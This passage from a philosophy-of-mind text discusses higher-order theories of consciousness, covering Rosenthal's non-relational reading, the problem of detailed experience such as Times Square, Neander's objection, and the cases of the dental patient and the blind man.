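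He proposes that higher-order representations work more like maps, which can show many things and their positions compactly. He admits that a map-like state may count as a perception rather than a thought. In that case, defenders of the non-relational reading could keep it only by giving up the claim that the higher-order state is a thought.

Rosenthal has another reply. He and Weisberg doubt that experience contains so much detail, since a person who glances at a dense grove may be aware of the trees as a group and not one by one. Lau and Brown's account of the twelve letters also suggests that a short thought could represent a scene as full of detail without including the detail. The experience of Times Square would then be like seeing a detailed scene, although there might be no fact about what most of the details looked like. This result is strange, but perhaps no stranger than an experience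 of generic red.

On the fully relational reading, a perception is conscious only in the respects that the higher-order thought gets right. If the thought leaves out the colour of a taxi, that colour is not conscious. The thought therefore needs as much detail as the experience has, so Gottlieb's problem does not favour this reading, even though the perception already contains the detail. A theorist can rely on the perception for the detail only by allowing it to shape the experience even where the thought omits something or gets it wrong. This brings back Neander's objection that a person can hardly count as conscious of a state when she is completely wrong about what it is like.

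A theorist who rejects the fully relational reading in favour of Rosenthal's view can also accept the dental patient's report that the experience was like being in pain, without positing a first-order pain. By the same reasoning, she has to accept that a blind man with a suitable thought about seeing red curtains is having an experience of red, even if his visual cortex is inactive.
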